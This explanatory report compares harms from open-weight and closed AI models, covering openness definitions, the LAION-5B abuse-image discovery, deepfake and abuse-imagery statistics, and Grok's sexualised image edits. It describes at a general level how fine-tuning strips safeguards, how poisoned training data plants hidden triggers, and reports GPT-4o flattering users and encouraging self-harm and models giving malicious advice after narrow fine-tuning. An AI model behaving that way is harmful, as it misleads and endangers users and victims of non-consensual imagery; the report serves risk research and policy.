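# Harms from open AI models: why they are easy to see but hard to count, and how they differ from the harms of proprietary systems

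## What is open about an open model, and who can see what?

An open AI model is one that its developer publishes for other people to download, run on their own machines and alter. The best-known chatbots instead use proprietary, or closed, models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models, which run on servers that the company or its partners control and which users reach over the internet. People have argued for years about which kind does more harm, and the question remains unsettled partly because people can observe different things about each. Anyone can examine an open model, but nobody can monitor how others use it on their own machines. The company behind a closed model can monitor its use, while outsiders see little of the model and depend on whatever figures the company chooses to publish.

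The developer of an open model publishes at least its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. A phone can translate a menu without a signal if its owner has already downloaded a language pack, which consists largely of weights. A chatbot has the same sort of weights, but far more of them. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, according to the model description quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026).

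Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters to make it draft new ones in the house format. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power and expertise than training a model from scratch, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, noted in its 2024 report on open weights. A published model that has been altered this way is called a derivative. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, holds more than 3 million public models, and developers have built over 170,000 derivatives on the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba alone. Both figures come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report.

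Developers train some safeguards against harmful use into the weights, so that a chatbot refuses a request for a forged prescription. They place others around the model, such as a filter that scans each request, or staff who close the account of a customer who keeps trying. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, argue that safety measures belong to the whole system more than to the model. Someone who downloads a model gets the trained refusals but not the filters, monitoring or account bans. For this reason, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and advised anyone deploying it to add their own guardrails.

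A student who types an essay question into a chatbot's website is using a hosted model. The request goes to a company's servers, where the company can log it, block it or close the user's account. A solicitor who runs a downloaded model on an office computer to summarise confidential files is using it locally, and the files never leave the office. Open models can be hosted or run locally, since a company can put the weights on its own servers and sell access. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, found that hosts can identify users and cut them off at any time, whereas locally run models are hard or impossible to monitor.

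Whether people run an open model themselves or use it through a host depends a good deal on hardware. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, needed at least eight data-centre processors costing about $200,000, even in a compressed form. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 would run on a personal computer. Prices change, but the largest open models have also grown, so most people probably use them through a host, while unmonitored home computers are more likely to run smaller ones. Renting a cloud server and installing the weights there falls between the two, but for the developer it is equivalent to local use because the developer never receives the requests.

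### Open weights and open source

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source". In AI the phrase mostly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explained. In ordinary software it means that anyone may read the source code, change it and pass it on. A programmer can work out why a program behaves as it does by reading its source code, but can't do the same with a model's weights, which can be hundreds of billions of numbers. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run the European Open Source AI Index, call the weights "the most inscrutable component".

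*The Open Source AI Definition*, published by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, sets the strict standard. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it, without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

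The final version of the definition does not require developers to share all their training data, as BigDATAwire (2024) noted when it appeared. Critics object that nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without its data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends the exemption on the grounds that the law often permits training on data that it forbids sharing, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Developers must still share any data they legally can. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed, although their weights could be downloaded.

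Common usage has not followed this definition. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says it "did not gain support", and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

A more forgiving way to sort models is to ask how much of each one the developer has released. The Linux Foundation's scheme does this. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, list 17 components, from the weights to the code that cleaned the training data, and group releases into classes:

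- Class III, "Open Model", covers the architecture (the layout of the model's calculations), the final weights and basic documentation. A user can run the model, fine-tune it and build a product on it.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training and testing, and the test data. Outsiders can check the developer's benchmark results.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, the code that prepared it and snapshots of the weights from earlier in training. Outsiders can audit the model from end to end and train a similar one.

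The framework also applies a pass-or-fail test to licences. A component counts as open only if its licence lets people use, study, modify and share it for any purpose (Le Hors, 2026, *MOT*). Many famous "open" models fail this test and so do not reach even Class III. Muse Spark Open comes with an acceptable-use policy, and a company that earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta before deploying it. DeepSeek's models use the permissive MIT licence, which has no such restrictions.

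Dingemanse and Liesenfeld score each model on 15 features of its availability, documentation and access. In the August 2026 edition of their index, OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus were near the top, while several Llama models and Grok 2 were well down the list. "Open" therefore describes a range, and a reader can't tell from the word alone which parts of a model the developer has released.

For misuse, though, the lowest rung, releasing the weights, matters most, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model regardless of what else the developer kept back. The data and code mainly help people who want to understand the model. A licence that forbids harmful use is hard to enforce against someone the developer cannot see, and White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence at all. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier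 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model later but can't do the reverse. If Hugging Face deleted a file, people who had already downloaded it could still share it. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central copy to withdraw.

### Who releases open models, and what they are good for

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM), along with Meta in the United States. In November 2026, People's Daily reported that Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open model by parameter count. A month earlier, Meta had released Muse Spark Open, which its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the most capable US open-weight model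 to date (AFP, *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*, 2026). Lambert agreed, but placed it behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, both released that summer. Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral have also published open weights. The developers who release their data and code as well are mostly research groups, such as Ai2 and EleutherAI, and their models are smaller. The strongest open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months.

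There are serious reasons to release a model's weights. Some research is impossible without them, because studying what happens inside a model requires access that a chat window doesn't give. Independent testers can also check a developer's claims on a copy that nobody can quietly change. Hospitals and banks may care most about privacy, since running a model locally lets them work on sensitive records without sending them to an AI company.

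Open weights also help competition. A small firm can build on a strong model without paying to train one, and it can switch hosts if the price goes up. People can adapt open models to needs that no large company is likely to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on their phone without a signal.

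Some of those making this case have a stake in it. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and Tse and colleagues wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which sells services built on its own open models. But the examples are concrete, and Tse and colleagues concede that weights alone do not let anyone reproduce a model's training. They also list being unable to see how people use a model among the main risks of releasing it. That risk and the privacy benefit both come from running the model locally, which keeps a fraudster's drafts as confidential as a patient's records.

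### The model, its use and the harm

Harm is damage that has happened, such as savings lost to a scam. Risk is how likely future damage is and how large it would be. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.

An observer studying any of these might want to see the model, what people do with it, or the damage that results. Who can see each of these things depends on where the model runs.

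| | Developer | User | Outside researcher | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open model run locally:** the model | Everything | Weights | Weights | Weights |
| **Open model run locally:** its use | Nothing | Own use | Nothing | Only what a seized device shows |
| **Open model hosted by a company:** the model | Everything, except the host's changes | Published weights, but not the host's changes | Published weights, but not the host's changes | Published weights, but not the host's changes |
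| **Open model hosted by a company:** its use | Requests, if it is also the host | Own use | What the host publishes | What the host reports or the law compels |
| **Closed model:** the model | Everything | Answers only | Answers, plus any access the company grants | Answers, plus what the company or the law provides |
| **Closed model:** its use | Requests | Own use | What the company publishes | What the company reports or the law compels |
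| **Resulting harm,** in all three cases | Cases that come to light | At most, the user's own part | Cases that come to light | Cases that come to light |

Open models are easy to see in the sense described in the table's first row. A graduate student, a journalist and a ministry can all download the same weights, try a harmful request and publish the output. They can do the same with any altered copy that has been posted publicly. Individual cases of harm are often visible too, because a victim complains or a prosecutor brings charges.

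Counting the harm open models cause requires knowing how many harmful acts involved one, and calculating a rate also requires knowing how often people use such models at all. Neither number is available when people run the models on their own computers. Suppose a pensioner loses her savings after receiving a fluent email that appears to come from her bank. She has the email and the bank has a record of the transfer, but neither shows whether the sender wrote the message with a Qwen derivative on a laptop, with a hosted chatbot or without AI. If the sender used a closed model, the provider may still hold a log of the request, which investigators who have a suspect can ask for, whereas the only record of a model run on a laptop may be on that laptop.

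Hosting an open model restores some of the record of how it is used, but that record is split among the hosts. Several companies may serve the same weights, each with its own filters and its own policy on logs. The developer sees only the traffic on its own servers, and no one can combine the records from every host.

The provider of a closed model sees more than the developer of an open one, because it can see requests and answers, but it can't see what customers do next. Tse and colleagues, comparing the two kinds of release, describe providers' view of actual downstream use as narrow. If a bookkeeper and a fraudster each ask for a polite letter about an overdue invoice, the provider sees the same request. It can count suspicious requests and closed accounts, but outsiders usually have to take its word for those counts. A closed provider may therefore report thousands of account bans in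 a year when the developer of an open model has nothing to report, and the comparison would not show which model did more damage.

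## Why does being able to inspect a model not make it safe?

The argument that openness brings safety comes from ordinary software. If a web browser's source code is public, for example, an outsider may notice that it stores passwords carelessly, find the faulty line and send in a correction, which the browser's maintainers can then release to everyone. A company that keeps its code private relies on its own staff and hired testers to find such faults, and it may prefer not to disclose the embarrassing ones.

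Tse and colleagues make much the same case for open models. Outsiders can check a developer's claims and search the model for errors and biases. They can also rehearse attacks with the tools a real attacker would use, which is harder with a closed model. More people can do these checks, including regulators, charities and firms that build on the model.

### What people found in LAION-5B

The best example of this working in AI involved training data. The non-profit research group LAION compiled and published LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion web links to images, each with a text description. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open image generators. According to Fortune (2023), a researcher who had seen keywords in a public dataset warned David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory in September 2023 that the dataset might contain child sexual abuse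 material.

Thiel could check because the list was public. Child-protection organisations keep digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which let a computer recognise an image without anyone looking at it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared the dataset with these fingerprints, then used similarity searches and image classifiers to look for more. He found hundreds of known abuse images and many new candidates that outside parties verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported totals of 3,226 suspected instances and 1,008 validated ones.

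LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. In August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) reported removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Thiel and from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada. It called this an upper limit on the links to material those organisations knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. Security researchers who find a security flaw in a program normally warn its maintainers before publishing, but LAION complained that it had heard of the findings from the press, a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks.

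Still, an outsider found a serious fault that LAION's filters had missed, and LAION corrected it. Outsiders could not have done this with the training data behind a closed model, or behind most open-weight models, whose developers also keep their data private. Stability AI, which released later versions of Stable Diffusion, described the training data of a 2024 model only as "a wide variety of data", some of it synthetic and some filtered from public sources. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may have discouraged the company from disclosing more.

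Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway built with funding from Stability AI, stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. It was the site's most popular image generator, with over 6 million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), whose writers had pressed for the model's removal. Runway took it down in August 2024 and called this a planned retirement of old research models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel wanted the other "tainted models" withdrawn too.

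After Runway removed Stable Diffusion v1.5, other people uploaded copies. Comfy-Org's archive page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offers a file identical to Runway's, partly for testing older software. Months after the removal, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, recorded more than 3 million monthly downloads of the model from Hugging Face. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites a Hugging Face page for the model that was still up in October 2026.

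### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A fault in a program is usually in particular lines that a programmer can find and read. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so inspectors mostly have to run the model and see what it does, and they learn only about the situations they think to try.

This matters most when someone has hidden a fault on purpose. *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), cites research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave in response to specific prompts. Someone could use this method to make an invoice-checking model approve any bill with an odd reference code. An accountant could then download the weights and test thousands of ordinary bills without finding the fault.

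Auditors of image models have a milder version of the same problem. Hobbyists publish small add-on files (LoRAs) that teach an image generator a particular face or style. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that people who share LoRAs on Civitai, a site for image models, often use invented trigger words, so an auditor can't easily guess which prompt will show what a file does.

Even ordinary safety tests can give inconsistent results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to how they fine-tuned a model produced surprisingly different scores. More people can test an open model than a closed one, and testing uncovers real problems, but a test that finds none is weaker evidence of safety than a careful reading of a short program.

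After someone finds a fault in a model, the fix still has to reach its users. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter people excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month and which the company could not have recalled. If a developer releases corrected weights for an open model, they help only the people who install them.

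Ordinary software has this problem too, since many offices run programs that are years out of date. But a software fault usually threatens the people running the program, which gives them a reason to update. Someone using a model to write scam letters, by contrast, would rather keep the version that writes them. Releasing a better model does not necessarily displace a faulty one either. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had filtered the training data for later versions of Stable Diffusion, yet version 1.5 was still the most popular when Runway removed it.

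Models that a website deletes can reappear elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on the forum 4chan, found that the fine-tuned models people share to make them are hard to remove from the internet permanently. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, describes how such models moved suddenly and in large numbers from Civitai to an archive called CivArchive. When Civitai changed its policy, the number of new ones on the site fell only from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that deepfake enthusiasts also saved more than 5,000 models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

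Removal probably does put off casual users. Casper and colleagues accept that a model can become much less accessible once services stop offering it.

### How safeguards come off

Anyone running a model locally can leave out the filters that a company would place around it. Refusals trained into the weights aren't much more durable. Training a model to decline questions about poisons doesn't erase what it has learned about them, so further training can make it answer again. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Clever prompting can get past closed models' refusals too, but the provider has a chance to notice and respond.

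Someone who wants a model without refusals may not need to alter one, because other people share models they have already altered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face holds thousands of versions labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that somebody has deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of them are based on gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety tests. These numbers show how easily safeguards can be removed, but they don't measure harm, since some users may only want a model that will write violent fiction.

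Safeguards can also weaken unintentionally. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service emails changes the same weights that produce the model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Screening the examples for toxic material doesn't help, because they contain none. Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers don't know their fine-tuned models have become less safe.

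The settings that developers prefer can make the loss worse. *DataRx* (2026) compared two learning rates, one ten times the other. The learning rate determines how far each step of training moves the weights. The higher rate generally made the fine-tuned models more accurate at their new tasks, so a developer who checked only accuracy would choose it. But it also made attacks on the models' safeguards succeed considerably more often.

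General damage to the model does not seem to explain why fine-tuning weakens its safeguards. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared fine-tuning with random changes of the same size to a model's weights. Fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers, as counted by an automated checker, by about 14 points, while the random changes produced no detectable rise. In another experiment, the model became better at its new task, summarising articles, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean still rose by 4.5 points. Both tests were exploratory, and the paper questions how far such automated checkers can be trusted.

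Among published models, the loss of safety varies widely. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared eight relatives of a small Llama model with the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions safely. Their safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average, although one scored 6 points higher. The eight included Meta's raw model from before that training, and without it the average loss is about 3 points. They also included at least one version whose maker had removed refusals on purpose. Among four relatives of a small Qwen model, safety did not fall on average. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce safety by accident, but a buyer can't assume that it has or hasn't done so in any particular model.

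Training a model on one narrow task can also change how it behaves on others. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on entirely different topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. These problems aren't limited to open models. Some of the fine-tuning experiments used closed models, through services that let customers train their own version, but in those cases the company still holds the altered model and can test it or switch it off.

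### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Many people use models built on top of other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, and that 7% of downloads went to models that had been altered two or more times. A derivative keeps most of what its parent learned, including the parent's faults. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models support a large share of applications, one unresolved bias or weakness can cause failures in many of them at once.

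Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a serious example of this. *What Lurks Within?* found that it was the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety group Thorn reported that models built on it were still the most popular means of generating abuse imagery in dark-web communities. Thorn attributed the risk partly to abuse images in the model's training data and partly to the combination of adult pornography with innocent pictures of children. If Thorn is right, removing only the illegal images would not have eliminated the risk.

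It can be hard to tell which models have inherited a fault. Researchers can compare two sets of weights to judge whether one came from the other, but covering all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, according to Casper and colleagues. The methods also struggle with models made by combining several others. The more people who have altered a model, the more chances there have been for someone to add a hidden fault.

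A shared ancestor can make repairs easier as well. Han and Takahashi made a small patch from the safety-trained Llama model and applied it to the model's relatives without retraining them. Safety scores rose by about 8.5 points on average, more than they had originally fallen. With the Qwen models, the safety gains came with more needless refusals and a greater loss of general ability. A company worried about accidental damage could use a patch like this, but someone who wanted the refusals gone could just leave it off.

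### Building safety into the weights

People can undo a model's refusals because the model still has the underlying knowledge. A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using several stages of filtering to keep material about biological threats out of a language model's training data. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

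The resulting model withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. Casper and colleagues report that defences added after the main training withstood several hundred steps at most when other researchers tested them. O'Brien is the second author of their paper, so their assessment is not independent. Bengio and colleagues also report evidence that filtering is more robust, but Casper contributed to that report too.

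O'Brien's filtering method threw out many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper. Someone running such a model at home could connect it to a search engine, and nobody would be monitoring its searches.

Other experiments suggest that filtering lasts best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It does less to prevent toxic language or block niche scientific topics, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Some dangerous information is also too useful to leave out, such as the information a model needs to repair security holes. Nobody yet knows whether larger models need stricter filtering, but Casper and colleagues add that they may if they can learn a subject from fewer examples.

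Developers can also train a model normally and then try to make its dangerous knowledge hard to recover. "Unlearning" methods suppress chosen knowledge, and tamper-resistant training is meant to keep it suppressed when someone retrains the model. So far these defences are fragile. In research cited by Bengio and colleagues, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. New defences often survive thousands of examples in their inventors' tests, but other researchers usually break them with far fewer. The methods that last longer tend to leave the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

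Özcan and colleagues reply that it is far too early to dismiss these methods, and they want developers to invest more in them. That is a fair argument for more research, but more research does not protect models already in circulation. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material might take attackers longer, but how much longer is unclear.

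Their paper sets out 16 open technical problems, in five areas:

| Area | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| **Training data** | Which kinds of harm filtering can prevent; how to filter in many languages and for larger models; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| **Training methods** | How to make unlearning survive tampering; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model using harmful information that it looks up |
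| **Tests of altered models** | How to build rigorous common tests; which alterations represent the worst case; how to find the attacks and defences that matter without trying them all; how to test thousands of models |
| **Staged release** | Whether users could reconstruct the private part of a model that runs partly on a company's server; how to make such split models cheap and fast enough; whether encryption or locking a model to particular hardware is practical |
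| **Tracing models** | How to mark weights so that the mark survives alteration; how to establish the ancestry of models on a large scale; how to prove what training a model has had |

Because a developer cannot withdraw model weights once they are published, it may release a model in stages. It first gives people limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and improves the safeguards before deciding whether to publish the weights. A developer can also test an altered copy beforehand. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI reached this judgement without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

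Developers publish little about most of this work. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded open model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting data for safety, though some of these described later safety training rather than filtering of the original data. Only the gpt-oss documentation covered tests of a deliberately altered model, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. A developer may have done such work without reporting it, but a hospital choosing between two models would have no way of knowing.

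## What is known about sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery made with open image models?

Sexual images of real people made without their consent, and images of child sexual abuse, are the best-documented harm from open models. People share both the tools and the images in places researchers can visit, so researchers have good counts of files, downloads and reports. They have much poorer counts of victims and can seldom tell which model made a particular image.

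### How open image models came to be used this way

People faked sexual photographs long before AI image generators, and tools for "undressing" someone in a photograph spread from 2017 onwards. These methods took skill or gave unconvincing results. *Video Deepfake Abuse* dates the change to 2022, when two much better image generators appeared. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a closed model. The company said it had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, and it blocked requests for explicit content or named celebrities and suspended suspicious users. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with open weights and a filter for explicit images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off.

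The paper found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people, although researchers did get it to produce some explicit pictures. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion became common tools for making sexual images of particular people. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the two models differed in training data as well as openness, and outsiders would have had more trouble finding misuse of DALL-E 2.

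At first, people mostly made fakes of celebrities. Within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, developers had published a way to teach an image model a particular face from a few photographs, so people could also make fakes of classmates and colleagues. LoRA add-ons, which hobbyists share on Civitai, made this even easier. One person trains the add-on at home, and anyone else can then use it with the base model.

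Other people built "nudify" apps and websites on top of open models, for customers with no technical knowledge. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a count of 34 such services that drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023. The operators host the models and could block requests, but they have little reason to because they are selling the images.

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, call the arrival of open image models in 2021–2022 a "step-change" that let people without technical expertise misuse them to make child abuse imagery.

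### Counting the models

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted models that Civitai users share for imitating real people. Uploaders tag their models, and the "Celebrity" tag marks those meant to produce a recognisable person. The researchers found 34,439 models with this tag, which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Four-fifths were LoRAs. Some of the people imitated were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

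The researchers also classified 15,349 models by their names and descriptions. All were based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open image model from Black Forest Labs, and came from Civitai or Hugging Face. About 2,000 were meant to imitate a real person, and 96% of those targeted women. Uploads to Civitai jumped when Flux came out in August 2024. By December, 44% of the new Flux LoRAs in the sample were deepfake models.

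These counts of files and downloads are only a loose proxy for harm. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and had no way to count the ones other people made. A single download might lead to no images or to thousands. Some of the models also may not have been meant for sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. The study also missed any models that people shared privately.

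A few enthusiasts posted a large share of the "Celebrity" models. Of the 2,804 accounts that posted them, half posted only one model, while a single account posted 975.

Civitai also let its users pay one another for custom work, and a paid request is better evidence of what someone wanted than a download is. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 public requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They confirmed that 323, about 7%, asked for the likeness of a real person, disproportionately female celebrities. At least 24 of these came with example images that Civitai had rated as adult. These counts are small, but the true number of explicit requests may be higher, because the GPT models used for sorting refused to process the most explicit pictures and the researchers had to rely on titles and descriptions.

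Video deepfakes followed a few years later. *Video Deepfake Abuse* searched several online communities for the names of ten popular open video models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the hits in three adult forums on Reddit, compared with 16% in three general ones. On Civitai, 94% of the adult videos the paper could match to a model came from Wan, but so did 91% of the other videos, so Wan's lead there mostly reflects its general popularity. The paper also assumes that people use the same models for sexual deepfakes as for pornography in general, which is plausible, but the search counts can't confirm it.

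### What the figures on child abuse imagery cover

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has legal permission to search for child abuse imagery and assess it, and works to get it taken down. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the charity's analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. These came from 491 reports, up from 193 the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

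The total rose by only 14%, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Subtracting the videos shows that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. The foundation's analysts think some people moved from stills to video as open video models improved, though they don't keep records of this.

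The number of still images then rose again. The foundation found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The 2025 total was unusually low, but the six-month figure also nearly matches the total for all of 2024. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and sex.

The Internet Watch Foundation reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that AI-generated material is still a fairly small share of the illegal content it deals with.

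All these figures cover only what analysts found and confirmed. The foundation warns that they depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. They also leave out files that people keep on their own computers or share through encrypted networks. Analysts must also recognise an image as artificial. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), they look for signs such as obvious mistakes, or rely on the victim's word. Sometimes they can tell only because they know the child and that the event never happened. A convincing fake of an unknown child could therefore be recorded as a photograph, and this becomes more likely as the models improve.

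In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. *Video Deepfake Abuse*, which cites these figures, notes that the reports include grooming guides and nudify apps as well as images.

The best evidence of which tools offenders use is what they tell one another. The Internet Watch Foundation describes open models as their "tool of choice", because the models run locally and nobody moderates the requests. Members of dark-web forums advise against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, because they fear being traced. Some forums ban people who try to use such services. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims.

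This is strong evidence about people who try hard to stay anonymous, who have the most to gain from running a model locally, but weaker evidence about a teenager who puts a classmate's photograph into an app. Nobody can reliably sort the foundation's 8,029 items by tool either, because their creators can remove the metadata that sometimes identifies the model.

### What victims and teenagers report

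Surveys could reach victims whose images analysts never find, but the existing ones measure different things. Hawkins and colleagues cite an American survey in which 15% of high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, though hundreds of those students could have heard of the same picture. They also cite a British survey in which 13% of teenagers had "experienced" a sexually explicit deepfake, which could mean seeing one or appearing in one.

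Other surveys measured how many young people fear becoming victims, not how many have. The Internet Watch Foundation cites research from 2026 in which 60% of young people in Britain worried that someone would use AI to make inappropriate images of them. In a 2024 survey by Girlguiding, 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 had similar concerns about fake images or impersonation.

Children's own reports come closer to a count of victims. In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a service that the foundation runs with the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. By the end of June, 268 reports of suspected fakes had been confirmed as child sexual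 abuse material and acted on, according to the ESCB, an English child-safeguarding board. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. Many children presumably tell nobody, so the rise could partly mean that more of them know about the service.

Police cases give some idea of who makes sexual deepfakes. In South Korea in 2024, people circulated thousands of them through groups on the messaging app Telegram, with victims at more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. The Internet Watch Foundation, which describes the case, doesn't say which models were used to make the images.

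Some of the research on what victims suffer predates today's image models. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of people whose childhood abuse had been photographed or filmed lived in constant fear of being recognised, and 30% had already been recognised. Offenders can now use AI to make new images of the same victims. The foundation describes the case of a woman it calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties. Photographs her abuser took of her as a young child have circulated for years, and offenders have trained LoRAs on them and given the LoRAs away.

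### The same harm from a closed system

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a closed system with an account on the social network X. In December 2025, xAI added image editing. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same thread. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

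Because the images were public, several groups could estimate independently how many were sexual. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

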